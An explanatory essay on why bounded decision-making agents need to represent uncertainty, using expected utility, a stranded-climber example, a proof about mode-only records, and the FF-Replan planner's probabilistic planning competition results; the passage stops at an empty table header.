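# Why bounded agents must represent uncertainty, and when they can ignore it

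## What it means to represent uncertainty

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choice will lead to. An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a chess program. Some agents keep track of several things that might happen and how probable each one is. Others settle on a single best guess and act as if it were certain. Guessing takes less time, memory and computing power, which matters because real agents are bounded, meaning they have limited amounts of all three.

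An agent that remembers only the most probable outcome of each action in each situation discards information it needs to compare those actions. A bounded agent should therefore also store something about the less probable outcomes, unless doing so takes more time or memory than the better choices are worth. Poole and Mackworth make the first point in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, where they say that an agent has to consider what may happen as well as what is most likely, because some possible outcomes may be much worse than others.

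### Expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the vocabulary with a walker who must decide whether to bring an umbrella. The situation is the circumstances in which the walker must choose, here a long walk ahead and a 60% chance of rain. The possible actions are taking the umbrella and leaving it at home. The state of the world, which the walker does not control, is either rain or no rain. The action and the state together produce one of three outcomes: wet, dry but carrying an umbrella, or dry with free hands. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. A distribution lists all the possible outcomes, or states, with their probabilities, which add up to one.

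The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome counting in proportion to its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum runs over every outcome o, P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent does a, and U(o) is the utility of o. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes a bet that loses €10 or wins €20 with equal probability. If utility equals the amount in euros, the bet has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 20 = 5. An agent that maximizes expected utility accepts it, since declining is worth 0.

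If the walker in the umbrella example assigns a utility of 0 to getting wet, 5 to staying dry but carrying the umbrella, and 10 to staying dry with free hands, then taking the umbrella is worth 5 for certain and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same and rain is still the more likely state, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. A ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough to determine the choice. *Boundedly rational agents*, on the Alignment Forum, makes the general point that preferences must be quantitative before an agent can combine them with probabilities.

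In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern justified choosing by this average by showing that an agent behaves as if it maximized the expectation of some utility function when its preferences among gambles meet three conditions. First, the agent can compare any two gambles, and its preferences never run in a circle. Second, no gamble is infinitely better than another. Third, mixing two gambles with the same other gamble, in the same proportions, never reverses the preference between them. Human choices break the third condition often enough that economists have built rival theories without it, including prospect theory. These theories also weigh unlikely outcomes, so an agent that had kept only the likeliest outcome could not apply them either. As Schwarz points out in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the rule concerns which act to choose and leaves the process open, so it does not settle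 whether the agent must hold its probabilities in an explicit form.

### Mode, mean and sample

Agents without the resources to represent a whole distribution store something smaller, commonly the mode (the most probable value) or the mean (the probability-weighted average). The course notes *Point estimates* define both and warn that a single best guess does not show how uncertain it is. An agent can also store a random sample, which is one value drawn from the distribution, so a value with probability 0.3 is drawn 30% of the time.

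For a lopsided distribution these differ a lot. Suppose a boiler repair takes one hour with probability 0.4, two hours with probability 0.3, and ten hours with probability 0.3, because the plumber sometimes has to send for a part. The mode is one hour. The mean is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 hours, a duration that never occurs. A sample may be one, two or ten hours. (The median, the point at which the running total of probability passes one half, is two.)

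Which of these is the best guess depends on what mistakes cost. The table below shows the costs for the boiler, with the lowest in each column in bold.

| Guess | Chance of being wrong | Average error (hours) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode, 1 hour | **0.60** | 3.0 | 24.6 |
| Median, 2 hours | 0.70 | **2.8** | 19.6 |
| Mean, 4 hours | 1.00 | 3.6 | **15.6** |
| A fresh random sample | 0.66 | 3.84 | 31.2 |

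Sher (2013) showed in *Appropriate and Inappropriate Estimation Techniques*, a computer vision paper written in the 1980s, that the pattern is general. Unless mistakes carry no penalty, the mode is reliably the best guess only when every mistake carries the same penalty, so that missing by one hour is as bad as missing by nine. The mean is the best guess when the penalty is proportional to the squared distance between guess and truth, and the median is best when it is proportional to the distance itself.

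Sher's coin game illustrates the condition. A player guesses the toss of an unfair coin and wins $1 for a correct guess. Guessing tails when the coin lands heads loses $1, and guessing heads when it lands tails loses $2, so the two mistakes cost $2 and $3 compared with a correct guess. If heads is only slightly more likely, a player who follows the mode guesses heads at an expected cost of about 0.5 × $3 = $1.50, which is 50% more than the expected cost of about $1 for guessing tails. Heads becomes the better guess only when its probability exceeds 60%.

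Storing only the mean can also mislead an agent. Suppose the boiler's owner must leave in five hours, and the repair has utility only if it is finished by then. An agent that stores only the mean repair time of four hours would expect it to be, but the probability is 0.7. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the outcomes, which generally differs from the utility of the average outcome.

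A single sample is usually a worse one-off guess than the mode or the mean, and in the table it has the largest squared error. But repeated samples come to resemble the distribution, which repeated copies of the mode or the mean do not. An agent that draws afresh each time will get the ten-hour repair in about 30 of 100 draws, while the mode is one hour every time.

### Effects, states and theories

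*Agent Design Space* (Poole and Mackworth, 2023) separates uncertainty about the effects of actions, discussed so far, from uncertainty about the present state. Its examples of uncertain effects include a delivery robot whose wheels may slip and a teacher who knows exactly what the students know but cannot predict what an explanation will do. A doctor is uncertain about the present state, because the patient already has a particular disease but several diseases fit the symptoms. The best the doctor can do is hold a probability distribution over those diseases. A distribution over the possible states of the world, given everything the agent has observed so far, is called a belief state.

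The line between uncertainty about the state and uncertainty about an action's effects is partly a choice of description. Poole and Mackworth note that if an agent cannot see the whole state, an action with random effects is equivalent to a predictable one whose effect depends on something hidden, such as a wet patch under a robot's wheel. The distinction is still useful in practice because reasoning about hidden states takes a lot of computation. Poole and Mackworth think uncertainty from sensing is probably the complication on their list that makes reasoning hardest.

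An agent may also be unsure which theory of the world is right. Schwarz discusses Daniel Ellsberg's urn of 300 balls, of which 100 are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3. Suppose the agent gives equal credence to two theories, that the other 200 balls are all green and that they are all blue. Its probability for green on the first draw is then 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3, the same as for red, so the two are interchangeable for a single bet. If someone then draws a green ball and puts it back, the all-blue theory is ruled out. The probability of green on the next draw rises to 2/3, while the probability of red stays at 1/3. An agent that had stored only the 1/3 probability for green, and nothing about the two theories, could not have worked this out.

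In *Decision-making under uncertainty*, Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction between chance in the world and ignorance of the right probabilities. They argue that the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions, captures chance well enough but does not handle ignorance robustly. A Stanford HAI interview about a textbook on decision algorithms adds uncertainty about how others will respond. An agent can often handle this like the other kinds of uncertainty by treating other people as part of its environment, but this works badly when they are trying to outwit it.

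### What limited time and memory change

The formula for expected utility does not account for the memory and computation needed to use it. Schwarz illustrates the storage problem with a robot that has opinions about 50 yes-or-no propositions, "an absurdly small number". These combine into 2^50 possible worlds, about 1.1 quadrillion, and without further assumptions the robot needs a probability and a utility for each. At eight bytes per number, that takes about 18 petabytes, all of which the robot would have to revise as new information came in.

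Robot designers avoid storing a separate probability for every combination of propositions. One shortcut is to use the fact that many propositions are irrelevant to one another once the agent knows a third. Warm weather makes open windows and people on the street both more likely, but if the robot already knows that it is warm, seeing an open window may give it no more information about the street. The robot can then store five numbers instead of seven, and the saving grows quickly with more propositions. Another shortcut is to assume that the distribution has a particular shape. A robot unsure of its distance from the charging station can store a bell curve, which takes two numbers, a mean and a variance.

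So an agent seldom has to choose between a single guess and quadrillions of entries. Where a bell curve fits, the agent can keep track of uncertainty by storing one extra number. But a bell curve doesn't fit every case. One with the boiler repair's mean and variance would assign a probability of about 16% to the repair taking negative time.

Computation also takes time, which the ideal theory ignores. Poole and Mackworth note that it may be of little use to spend ten minutes deriving what was best ten minutes ago. The statistician Leonard Savage imagined a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from the definition of π, so complying fully with the theory means computing it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes a more recent ideal with the same gap. This theoretical agent, AIXI, considers every computable environment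 and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, but takes no account of its own computing.

One response is to subtract a penalty for thinking from the agent's expected utility. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Braun (2011) give an agent default probabilities for picking each action. The agent maximizes its expected utility minus α times a measure of how far it departs from those defaults, where α is the utility lost per unit of information processing. If two actions have utilities 1 and 0 and the agent picks each half the time by default, it picks the better action 99% of the time at α = 0.2 and 73% of the time at α = 1. As α grows further, its choices return toward the default. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes a similar approach in cognitive science, called resource-rational analysis, in which researchers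 include a penalty for using cognitive resources in the agent's utility function and look for the best decision rule.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), changed the thing to optimize. They go through four standards of rationality, and chess shows how these differ. Perfect rationality requires the best move at every instant, which no real machine can deliver. Calculative rationality requires only that the program eventually find the move that was right when it began thinking, perhaps 10^50 times too late. Metalevel rationality requires the best possible sequence of calculations for each move, but picking that sequence takes calculation too, and may be harder than picking the move. Bounded optimality, the standard Russell and Subramanian favor, applies to the whole program. Fix a machine M and a range of environments E with their probabilities. The bounded-optimal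 program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run,

where V is the expected utility that the program earns when it actually runs on that machine, delays included. A chess computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold only finitely many programs, and under tournament rules at least one of them must have the best expected score. Finding it is another matter. Russell and Subramanian joke that they are not yet ready to announce its identity, and their proofs cover a much simpler class of problems, such as a machine that sorts mail.

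In that simpler class, the standard makes the need to represent uncertainty depend on the time available. One of their examples has two decision procedures, one that takes five seconds and earns an expected reward of 0.5 and another that takes seven seconds and earns 0.7. They prove that with a fixed deadline, the best program is the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. Suppose the five-second procedure considers only the most likely outcome and the seven-second one works through the whole distribution. The machine should use the distribution if it has eight seconds, but if it has only six, no program built from these two procedures does better than using the most likely outcome.

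A mode-only agent stores the most likely outcome or state and nothing about the alternatives. Whether this is a bad design depends on how much expected utility the agent loses by keeping only the mode, and on when the time and memory it saves are worth that loss.

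## The stranded climber: why the most likely outcome is not enough

Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, asked when a planning program that ignores chance does worse than one that reasons about it. In one of their examples, a person is stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen. If the person calls for help, passers-by will certainly put the ladder back up. The person can also climb down without it, with a 40% chance of a fatal fall.

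Some planners simplify such a problem by deleting every outcome of an action except the most likely one, then looking for the shortest plan that reaches the goal. The blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* applies this method to the person on the roof. In the simplified problem, the person can't fall, so climbing down always works and takes one step. Calling for help takes two, because the person still has to come down the ladder. The planner therefore chooses climbing down without help, which has a 40% chance of killing the person, even though calling for help would never kill them.

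*Climber*, a problem file by Thiébaux and Little on the website of the 2008 planning competition, gives the odds of a fall as "50-50" in the story and 0.4 in the code. This small discrepancy matters a lot to an agent that considers only the most likely outcome. At 0.4 that outcome is a safe landing, but at 0.5 a fall is just as likely, and the agent needs a tie-breaking rule that has nothing to do with how dangerous the climb is.

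The goal in the file is only to reach the ground alive, so nothing counts against calling except the extra step. Suppose instead that calling has a cost c, for the wait and the embarrassment. Let safety be worth 1 and death 0, and let p be the probability of climbing down safely. Then

EU(climb) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

EU(call) = 1 − c

and the person should climb only if p is greater than 1 − c. With c = 0.1, that means climbing only when the chance of success is above 90%. The table compares the original roof with an easier one.

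| | Dangerous roof | Easy roof |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of climbing down safely | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Expected utility of climbing | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Expected utility of calling | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Best action | Call | Climb |
| Mode-only record for climbing | "Safe" | "Safe" |

A mode-only agent has the same record for both roofs, but it should climb the easy one and call on the dangerous one. If it trusts the record, it climbs both and loses 0.3 in expected utility on the dangerous roof. If it distrusts the record and always calls, it loses 0.09 on the easy roof. A designer who knew how common each kind of roof was could build in the better habit (always calling, if more than about 23% of roofs are dangerous), but the agent would still choose wrongly on the kind of roof that habit doesn't suit.

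### A general proof

The argument does not depend on roofs, or even on modes. Take two situations, S and T, in which the agent has the same actions available and the same utilities. Let R(S) be the record that the agent keeps of S, and let Best(S) be the set of actions with the highest expected utility in S. Suppose that

1. R(S) = R(T), and
2. Best(S) and Best(T) have no action in common.

Because R(S) = R(T), a rule that uses only the record returns the same action a in both situations. If a is in Best(S), it is not in Best(T), so the agent chooses wrongly in T. Otherwise, the agent chooses wrongly in S. So every rule that uses only the record is wrong in at least one of the two situations.

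A cleverer rule can't solve this problem, because its input lacks the necessary information. Choosing at random doesn't solve it either. An agent that climbs with probability r loses 0.3r on the dangerous roof and 0.09(1 − r) on the easy one, and no value of r makes both losses zero.

The same proof applies to an agent that stores only the mean. A boiler repair that always takes four hours has the same mean as the repair in the previous section, but it is certain to be finished within five hours, while the other has only a 0.7 chance. If the owner's utility is 1 for a repair finished in time, 0 for a late one and 0.8 for a fallback, the owner should go ahead with the predictable repair but use the fallback instead of the unpredictable one. An agent that knows only the mean cannot tell which repair it faces.

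The proof assumes that the agent has no other source of information. A climber who can see that the tiles are wet may not need a stored probability. The proof also assumes that both situations can arise. If every roof with the record "safe" has a 99% chance of success, the word "safe" works as a code for 0.99 and the agent loses nothing.

Finally, in the proof, an action is wrong if another has higher expected utility, however small the difference and however rare the situation. The proof doesn't account for the resources needed to keep a better record. If one roof in a thousand is dangerous and the rest are easy, an agent that always climbs loses an average of 0.0003 in utility per roof. Storing a probability for each roof is a mistake if the resources it takes are worth more than that.

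### When the mode is enough

The record changes from "fall" to "safe" as p passes 0.5, while the best action changes from calling to climbing as p passes 1 − c. These thresholds coincide only when c = 0.5, so this is the only case in which the proof does not apply to the climber. In that case, a mode-only agent makes the best choice on every roof where one outcome is more likely, and at p = 0.5 the two actions are equally good.

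This fits Sher's condition that the mode is the best guess when all mistakes carry the same penalty. With c = 0.5, climbing and falling is 0.5 worse than calling, and calling when the climb would have been safe is 0.5 worse than climbing.

If calling costs nothing, it is at least as good as climbing on every roof, so the agent can ignore the record and call. If calling costs 1 or more, the agent can always climb. At every other cost except 0.5, two roofs can have the same record but opposite best actions. When the cost c is 0.3, for instance, the agent should call at p = 0.6 and climb at p = 0.8, though both records are "safe". When c = 0.8, it should call at p = 0.1 and climb at p = 0.4, though both records are "fall".

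### How much the agent has to store

An agent that always faces c = 0.1 doesn't need the exact probability. It can choose correctly every time if it records, for each roof, only whether p is above 0.9. This takes no more memory than recording the mode. The mode is a bad record here because it shows only whether p is above 0.5, while the decision depends on whether p is above 0.9.

But a yes-or-no entry made for one cost may be useless at another. Suppose neighbors with a ladder move in and the cost of calling drops to 0.005. The agent should now climb only if p is above 0.995. It should call if a roof has p = 0.99 and climb if a roof has p = 0.999, but its old entry is "yes" for both. The proof therefore applies to the yes-or-no entry just as it did to the mode.

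An agent that might face any set of utilities needs the whole distribution. If P and Q are different distributions over the same outcomes, some outcome must be more probable under P than under Q, because each distribution adds up to one. Suppose that outcome has probability 0.6 under P and 0.5 under Q, and the agent is offered a bet that costs 0.55 and pays 1 if it occurs. The bet is worth 0.05 under P, so the agent should accept it, but −0.05 under Q, so the agent should decline. A bet like this exists for every pair of different distributions, so a record that is the same for two different distributions will lead to a wrong choice for some utilities.

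In the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, Simeone (2026) proves that the distribution is also sufficient. His agent makes a single decision after an observation, knows how observations relate to the hidden state, and wants the highest average utility. Once it has worked out its belief state, it can forget the observation without losing any utility.

### Predicting several steps ahead

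A mode-only agent may try to do better by working through a whole plan, predicting the most likely result of each step given the predicted results of the steps before it. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and the most likely outcome of each has probability 0.9 regardless of what happened before. The probability that all ten steps go as predicted is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

The agent has still found the most likely single course of events, since any particular course with one surprise has a probability of at most about 4%. But events can go differently in many ways. Even with seven steps, the prediction fails more often than it succeeds.

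An agent that observes outcomes can replan after each surprise, so a failed prediction may only delay it. Replanning does not help if the surprise is a dead end, a state from which the agent can no longer reach its goal. Little and Thiébaux include avoidable dead ends among their conditions for a problem in which planning with probabilities is worthwhile.

Linking the most likely result of each step can also give the wrong final outcome when different paths end the same way. Suppose the climber lowers a foot over the edge in the dark. It lands on a drainpipe (A) with probability 0.4, on a bracket (B) with probability 0.3, or in some ivy (C) with probability 0.3. The drainpipe holds, and the climber gets down safely (X). The bracket and the ivy both give way, and the climber falls (Y).

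The most likely result of the first step is the drainpipe, which leads to safety, so the agent predicts a safe descent. But the probability of a fall is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The agent may even have correct entries for the later steps, which record that the bracket and the ivy both give way. It never uses them, because its entry for the first step contains only the drainpipe. That entry leaves out the two probabilities the agent would need to add to get 0.6.

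The chain of modes may not even be the most likely path. If the drainpipe held only 60% of the time, the path the agent predicts would have a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, while the path via the bracket, which ends in a fall, has a probability of 0.3.

### The mode depends on the description

On the original roof, the probability of getting down safely is 0.6 and the probability of a fall is 0.4. Suppose there are two safe ways to get down, by the front wall with probability 0.35 and by the back wall with probability 0.25. If the agent lists these as separate outcomes, the most likely outcome is the fall. An agent that keeps only the most likely outcome will then record "fall" instead of "safe" and call for help instead of climbing down, even though nothing about the roof has changed.

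The split does not change expected utility, because 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 is still 0.6. Splitting the falls instead can have the opposite effect. On a roof where the climber falls 70% of the time, an agent that distinguishes seven equally likely kinds of fall will give each a probability of 0.1, which makes a safe landing, at 0.3, the most likely outcome.

Merging all outcomes that have the same utility would put the two safe routes back together, but the record would then depend on tiny differences in utility. If the back wall tears the climber's trousers and this lowers that route's utility by 0.001, the two routes are separate again and the fall is the most likely outcome. The agent could instead merge outcomes with similar utilities, but then it has to decide how similar they must be, and redo the merging whenever its goals change.

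The way someone writes an action down can cause this problem in real planners. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a planner whose input language allows one random choice inside another. One version of the planner keeps only the most likely branch at each level. Suppose the climber goes by the gutter with probability 0.55 and falls 60% of the time there, and otherwise goes by the wall and falls about 16% of the time. The overall chance of a fall is 0.4, as before, but this version keeps the gutter and then the fall. If the programmer had written the same climb as a single choice between "safe" and "fall", it would have kept "safe".

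### Can an agent neglect rare outcomes?

A defender of the mode might grant all this for a 40% risk and still say that an agent can neglect outcomes that are really unlikely. On the easy roof that gives the right answer, since the best action is to climb as if the 1% risk did not exist. But this is because of the stakes as well as the probability. Let L be the amount by which a fall is worse than a safe landing. The person should climb only if

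(1 − p) × L < c.

So far L has been 1. Suppose the climber is carrying explosives, so a fall would be 50 times as bad. The cost of calling is still 0.1.

| Probability of a fall | Loss from a fall (L) | Expected loss from climbing | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | Call |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | Climb |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.5 | Call |
| 0.001 | 50 | 0.05 | Climb |

An agent that stores only the most likely outcome stores the same thing in all four rows. The 1% risk of a fall is negligible in the second row but decisive in the third. The third row even has a higher expected loss than the first, where a fall is 40 times as likely.

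A fixed cutoff, such as ignoring any outcome less than 5% likely, has the same weakness, and what it ignores also depends on how the outcomes are described. An agent with this cutoff would consider an 8% risk of falling, but would ignore the same risk if it were split into a 4% risk of falling to the left and a 4% risk of falling to the right. Small risks also accumulate. A roofer who takes a 1% risk of death on each descent has a 63% chance of dying within 100 descents.

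A cutoff can be justified for an agent with a different aim. Simeone considers a risk-averse agent that wants the best utility it can guarantee with a probability of, say, 95%. He proves that such an agent can choose optimally by taking a suitable set of states, without their probabilities, and assuming the worst state in it. The set must have a total probability of at least 95%. For the easy roof, it need contain only the safe landing, so the agent climbs. For the dangerous roof, it must include the fall, so the agent calls. Unlike the mode, the set distinguishes the two roofs, but finding a suitable set requires knowledge of the probabilities.

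This agent still climbs with the explosives when the risk is 1%, because the fall is outside the set, no matter how bad it is. Simeone points out that this kind of guarantee limits how often failures happen but doesn't limit how severe they are. He suggests that an agent concerned with safety should look at the average utility over the worst cases. In the worst 5% of cases on this roof, one climb in five ends in an explosion with a utility of −49 and the other four end safely, for an average of −9. Calling is worth 0.9 in every case, so an agent using this average calls.

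By this standard, the agent would also call on the easy roof without the explosives, where climbing averages 0.8 over the worst 5% of cases. That is more cautious than expected utility recommends. To calculate this average, the agent also needs to know more than the set, including how probable the fall is within those worst cases.

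## FF-Replan: a planner that kept only the most likely outcome and won

FF-Replan won the first international competition for planning under uncertainty in 2004. It uses FF, a classical planner, which searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal and assumes that every action has one certain result. FF can't use probabilities, so FF-Replan first removes them through a step called determinization, which replaces each action that has several possible outcomes with one or more actions that each have a single certain outcome.

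### The algorithm

The version that competed, as Yoon and colleagues describe it, works like this:

1. For each action, keep the outcome with the highest probability. Delete the others, along with all the probabilities.
2. Give FF the simplified problem, with the current state as the starting point, and get back a plan.
3. Run through the plan in the simplified model, and store each state along the way with the action to take there.
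4. Take the action stored for the current state and observe the new state.
5. Stop if the new state is the goal. If it is another stored state, return to step 4. If it is a surprise, return to step 2.

FF-Replan performs step 1 only once. After an unexpected outcome, it replans from the new state using the same model. If a robot hand drops a block ten times in a row, FF-Replan still makes the eleventh plan as if the grip were certain to hold.

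A later version, which keeps all outcomes, turns each one into a separate action with a guaranteed result. On the roof, "climb down" becomes two actions, "climb down and land safely" and "climb down and fall", and FF uses the first in its plan. To carry out the plan, the program translates this action back into "climb down", which can still end in a fall. This all-outcomes version records what might happen but not how probable it is, and it plans as if the agent could choose the outcome. Its record is the same for the dangerous roof and the easy one, so the proof about records applies to it too.

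### The 2004 competition

*The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) describes the contest, which had ten planners from seven groups. A planner sent an action to a server, which simulated the result and returned the new state. Each planner had 15 minutes per problem, including planning time, to run up to 30 trials, or an average of 30 seconds per trial if it ran all 30.

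The table shows the total number of trials in which each version of FF-Replan reached the goal. Only the mode-only version was an official entry. Yoon and colleagues ran the other later on the same problems.

| Domain (number of problems) | Trials | Mode-only | All-outcomes | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (9) | 270 | 210 | 270 | 270 |
| Boxworld (5) | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
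| Tires, with roadside help (1) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Tires, without help (1) | 30 | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Filing (1) | 30 | 14 | 29 | 30 |
| Exploding blocks (1) | 30 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Tower of Hanoi (1) | 30 | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Travel (1) | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| **Total** | **600** | **414** | **532** | |

The version of FF-Replan that kept only the most likely outcome had 360 of its 414 successes in Blocksworld, where a robot stacks blocks, and Boxworld, where vehicles deliver boxes. These domains supplied 14 of the 20 problems. The only planner to match or beat FF-Replan on all 14 was J1, which used human-written hints about the domains and never reached the goal on the other six problems. Younes and colleagues attributed FF-Replan's win mainly to the large share of problems like these, which were ordinary planning problems with some noise added.

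Noise of this kind does little harm because the planner can recover from a dropped block or a truck in the wrong city, and the intended result is always the most likely one. Pineda and Zilberstein report in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models* (2019) that picking up a block works 75% of the time in a 2008 version of Blocksworld. A robot that keeps trying needs 1 / 0.75 = 1.33 attempts on average. If the only thing to do after a failure is to try again, knowing about the 25% risk wouldn't change what the robot does.

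The two tire problems come close to a controlled experiment. In both, a car can get a flat whenever it drives. In the first, the driver can pay for roadside help, and both versions of FF-Replan reached the goal every time. In the second, the driver can't get help, so a flat without a spare leaves the car stranded. One of the two routes has spares along it, but neither version's model favors that route, and both failed in 23 of 30 trials.

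The exploding blocks and the Tower of Hanoi also have dead ends. A block may explode when the robot puts it down, destroying the table or a block that the goal requires. The robot should therefore put each block down on one it doesn't need until the explosion has happened, and only then build the tower. This precaution makes no sense in a model without explosions. (Yoon and colleagues write that only the all-outcomes version had any success here, but their table also credits the mode-only version with three trials.)

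In the travel problem, the mode-only version failed for the opposite reason. To finish a journey, the planner must repeat a "complete" action that rarely works. The most likely result is that nothing happens, so nobody ever arrives in the simplified model and FF finds no plan. The all-outcomes version keeps the rare success, plans on it, and tries again after each failure. With a 1 in 25 chance per attempt, one of the values in the 2008 version of the problem, this takes 25 attempts on average and works within 100 attempts 98% of the time. Ignoring the small probability made the mode-only version too pessimistic, so it gave up on a goal that it could almost certainly have reached.

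The mode-only version also failed some trials because it ran out of time. Its 14 successes at filing took an average of 60 seconds each, which used up 14 of the 15 minutes. In Blocksworld it failed two of the larger problems completely, apparently because FF was too slow. The all-outcomes version solved both. Yoon and colleagues suspect it did so because it could plan on accidentally dropping a block onto the table, which takes one action instead of the two needed to pick it up and put it down.

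### The 2006 problems

*Results of Probabilistic Track in the 5th International Planning Competition* (Bonet and Givan, 2006) lists four entrants, not including FF-Replan. Yoon and colleagues later ran FF-Replan on the same 135 problems, 15 in each of nine domains. Averaged over the domains, the all-outcomes version reached the goal in 77% of trials, against 54% for the official winner, FPG. It beat FPG in every domain except a packet-scheduling problem, where it scored 51% to FPG's 54%. The version that kept only the most likely outcome averaged 41%. It never reached the goal in three domains, and in the new travel domain it succeeded in 7% of trials, against 100% for the all-outcomes version.

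Five of the nine domains had dead ends, and the all-outcomes version still came first in three of them. Yoon and colleagues think this was mostly because it was fast enough to handle large problems. In a driving domain where the car can crash, for example, it scored 71%, while two of the four official entrants scored zero. Some problems were also easier than they looked. The new exploding blocks were less of a threat than the 2004 ones, and many tire problems needed no careful choice of route, though the planner seems to have been lucky on those that did.

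FF-Replan could also take many actions to reach the goal. In Blocksworld, the all-outcomes version averaged 73 actions per successful trial, compared with 37 for FOALP, an entrant that solved every problem. The mode-only version averaged 44, though it solved fewer problems. The domain included actions that move a whole tower of blocks at once, with a lower chance of success than moving a single block. The all-outcomes version treated every outcome as equally available, so it had no basis for avoiding these actions.

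### When replanning loses something that matters

Yoon and colleagues called their own planner a strawman and hoped that others would soon dethrone it. In the same year, Little and Thiébaux worked out which problems should give a planner like this trouble. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* restates their conditions informally:

- There is more than one path from the start to the goal.
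- Where two paths part, the agent's choice of action affects which one it is likely to follow.
- There is a dead end that the agent can make less likely by choosing differently, at a point where both choices still leave some chance of reaching the goal.

The roof example meets all three conditions. Blocksworld fails the third because it has no dead ends. A problem in which every action carries the same risk of disaster also fails it, because foresight can't reduce that risk.

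These conditions concern the chance of reaching the goal at all. If the agent also cares how long it takes or what it costs, replanning can do badly without any dead end. Suppose an action fails with probability q, and each failure costs d to put right before the agent can try again. The agent will have q / (1 − q) failures on average, so the expected cost of failure is

d × q / (1 − q).

A more reliable method is worth using if it adds less than this to the cost. With q = 0.25 and d = 1, the expected cost is a third of a unit, and a planner loses little by ignoring it. With d = 30, it is 10 units, which might justify a long detour. No finite d can represent a dead end, because the agent can't try again. Replanning can therefore replace foresight only where mistakes are minor and reversible.

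### Three ways to remove the probabilities

Little and Thiébaux compared three determinizations. Two match the two versions of FF-Replan. The third keeps all outcomes but assigns each a cost of −log p, where p is its probability. The three determinizations give the following costs on the dangerous roof, using natural logarithms.

| Determinization | Climb down safely | Call, then use the ladder | Choice |
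|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely outcome, shortest plan | 1 | 2 | Climb |
| All outcomes, shortest plan | 1 | 2 | Climb |
| All outcomes, cost −log p | 0.51 | 0 | Call |

Only the −log p costs solve the problem. A guaranteed outcome costs −log 1 = 0, and a safe climb costs −log 0.6 = 0.51. Adding these costs is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the lowest-cost plan is the one whose chosen outcomes are most likely to occur together. FF-style search still treats every action as deterministic, but the costs now encode the probabilities that the other two methods discard.

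The third method can also choose wrongly. Its costs depend only on probabilities, so on the easy roof it still chooses calling, at a cost of 0, over climbing, at 0.01, which is the wrong choice when calling reduces utility by 0.1. It also scores each path separately. Suppose one road reaches town with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in a bog. A second road leads at random into one of three lanes, each with probability 0.3, and all three reach town. The second road works 90% of the time, but each of its paths to town costs −log 0.3 = 1.20, so the planner takes the first road, which costs 0.69.

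### Sampling possible futures

Hindsight optimization brings the probabilities back while still using a fast classical planner. The program draws a random future in advance, fixing how each action will turn out at each time step, and then solves the resulting chance-free problem. It repeats this for many futures. Yoon and colleagues suggested choosing the action that most often comes first in the resulting plans.

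In the roof example, this vote gives the wrong answer. The climb is safe in about 60 of 100 sampled futures, and in those the shortest plan is to climb. In the other 40 the planner calls for help, so climbing wins the vote. The program does better if it tries each first action in all 100 futures and compares the results, because climbing reaches the goal in about 60 of them and calling reaches it in all 100. FF-Hindsight, a 2008 planner by Yoon and others, uses sampled futures in this second way to estimate how good a situation is.

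Estimates of this kind are too optimistic because the planner is given the outcomes in each sample before it chooses its actions. For example, suppose an agent can either take a sure 0.8 or play a game in which it wins 1 for correctly guessing a coin toss. The planner guesses correctly in every sample, so it values the game at 1, although the game is really worth 0.5.

Yoon and colleagues also tried a simpler repair called policy rollout. The program simulates each action several times with its real probabilities, uses FF-Replan to choose the actions that follow, and averages the results. This accounts for uncertainty in the next action's outcome, which FF-Replan ignores when planning. A prototype clearly improved the results on the 2006 exploding blocks problems.

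RFF, a planner that Teichteil-Königsbuch and others published in 2010, plans for unexpected outcomes in advance. It starts from a plan like FF-Replan's, picks states that the plan doesn't cover, and works out what to do there. It repeats this until the probability of reaching an uncovered state falls below a threshold.

### Keeping a few outcomes

Pineda and Zilberstein treat mode-only planning as one end of a range. They divide the outcomes of each action into primary outcomes, which the planner always allows for, and exceptions, which it allows for at most k times in a plan. Mode-only planning has one primary outcome per action and k = 0. With k = 1, the planner prepares for any one exception and assumes there won't be a second. After k exceptions, it makes a new plan.

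They tested this on a simulated racetrack where the car sometimes slips or accelerates in the wrong direction. The track has 34,897 states, and the aim is to finish in as few moves as possible. The table gives the average number of moves to reach each of three finish lines. The first three rows have one primary outcome per action.

| Model | Finish 1 | Finish 2 | Finish 3 | Planning time (mode-only = 1) |
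|---|---|---|---|---|
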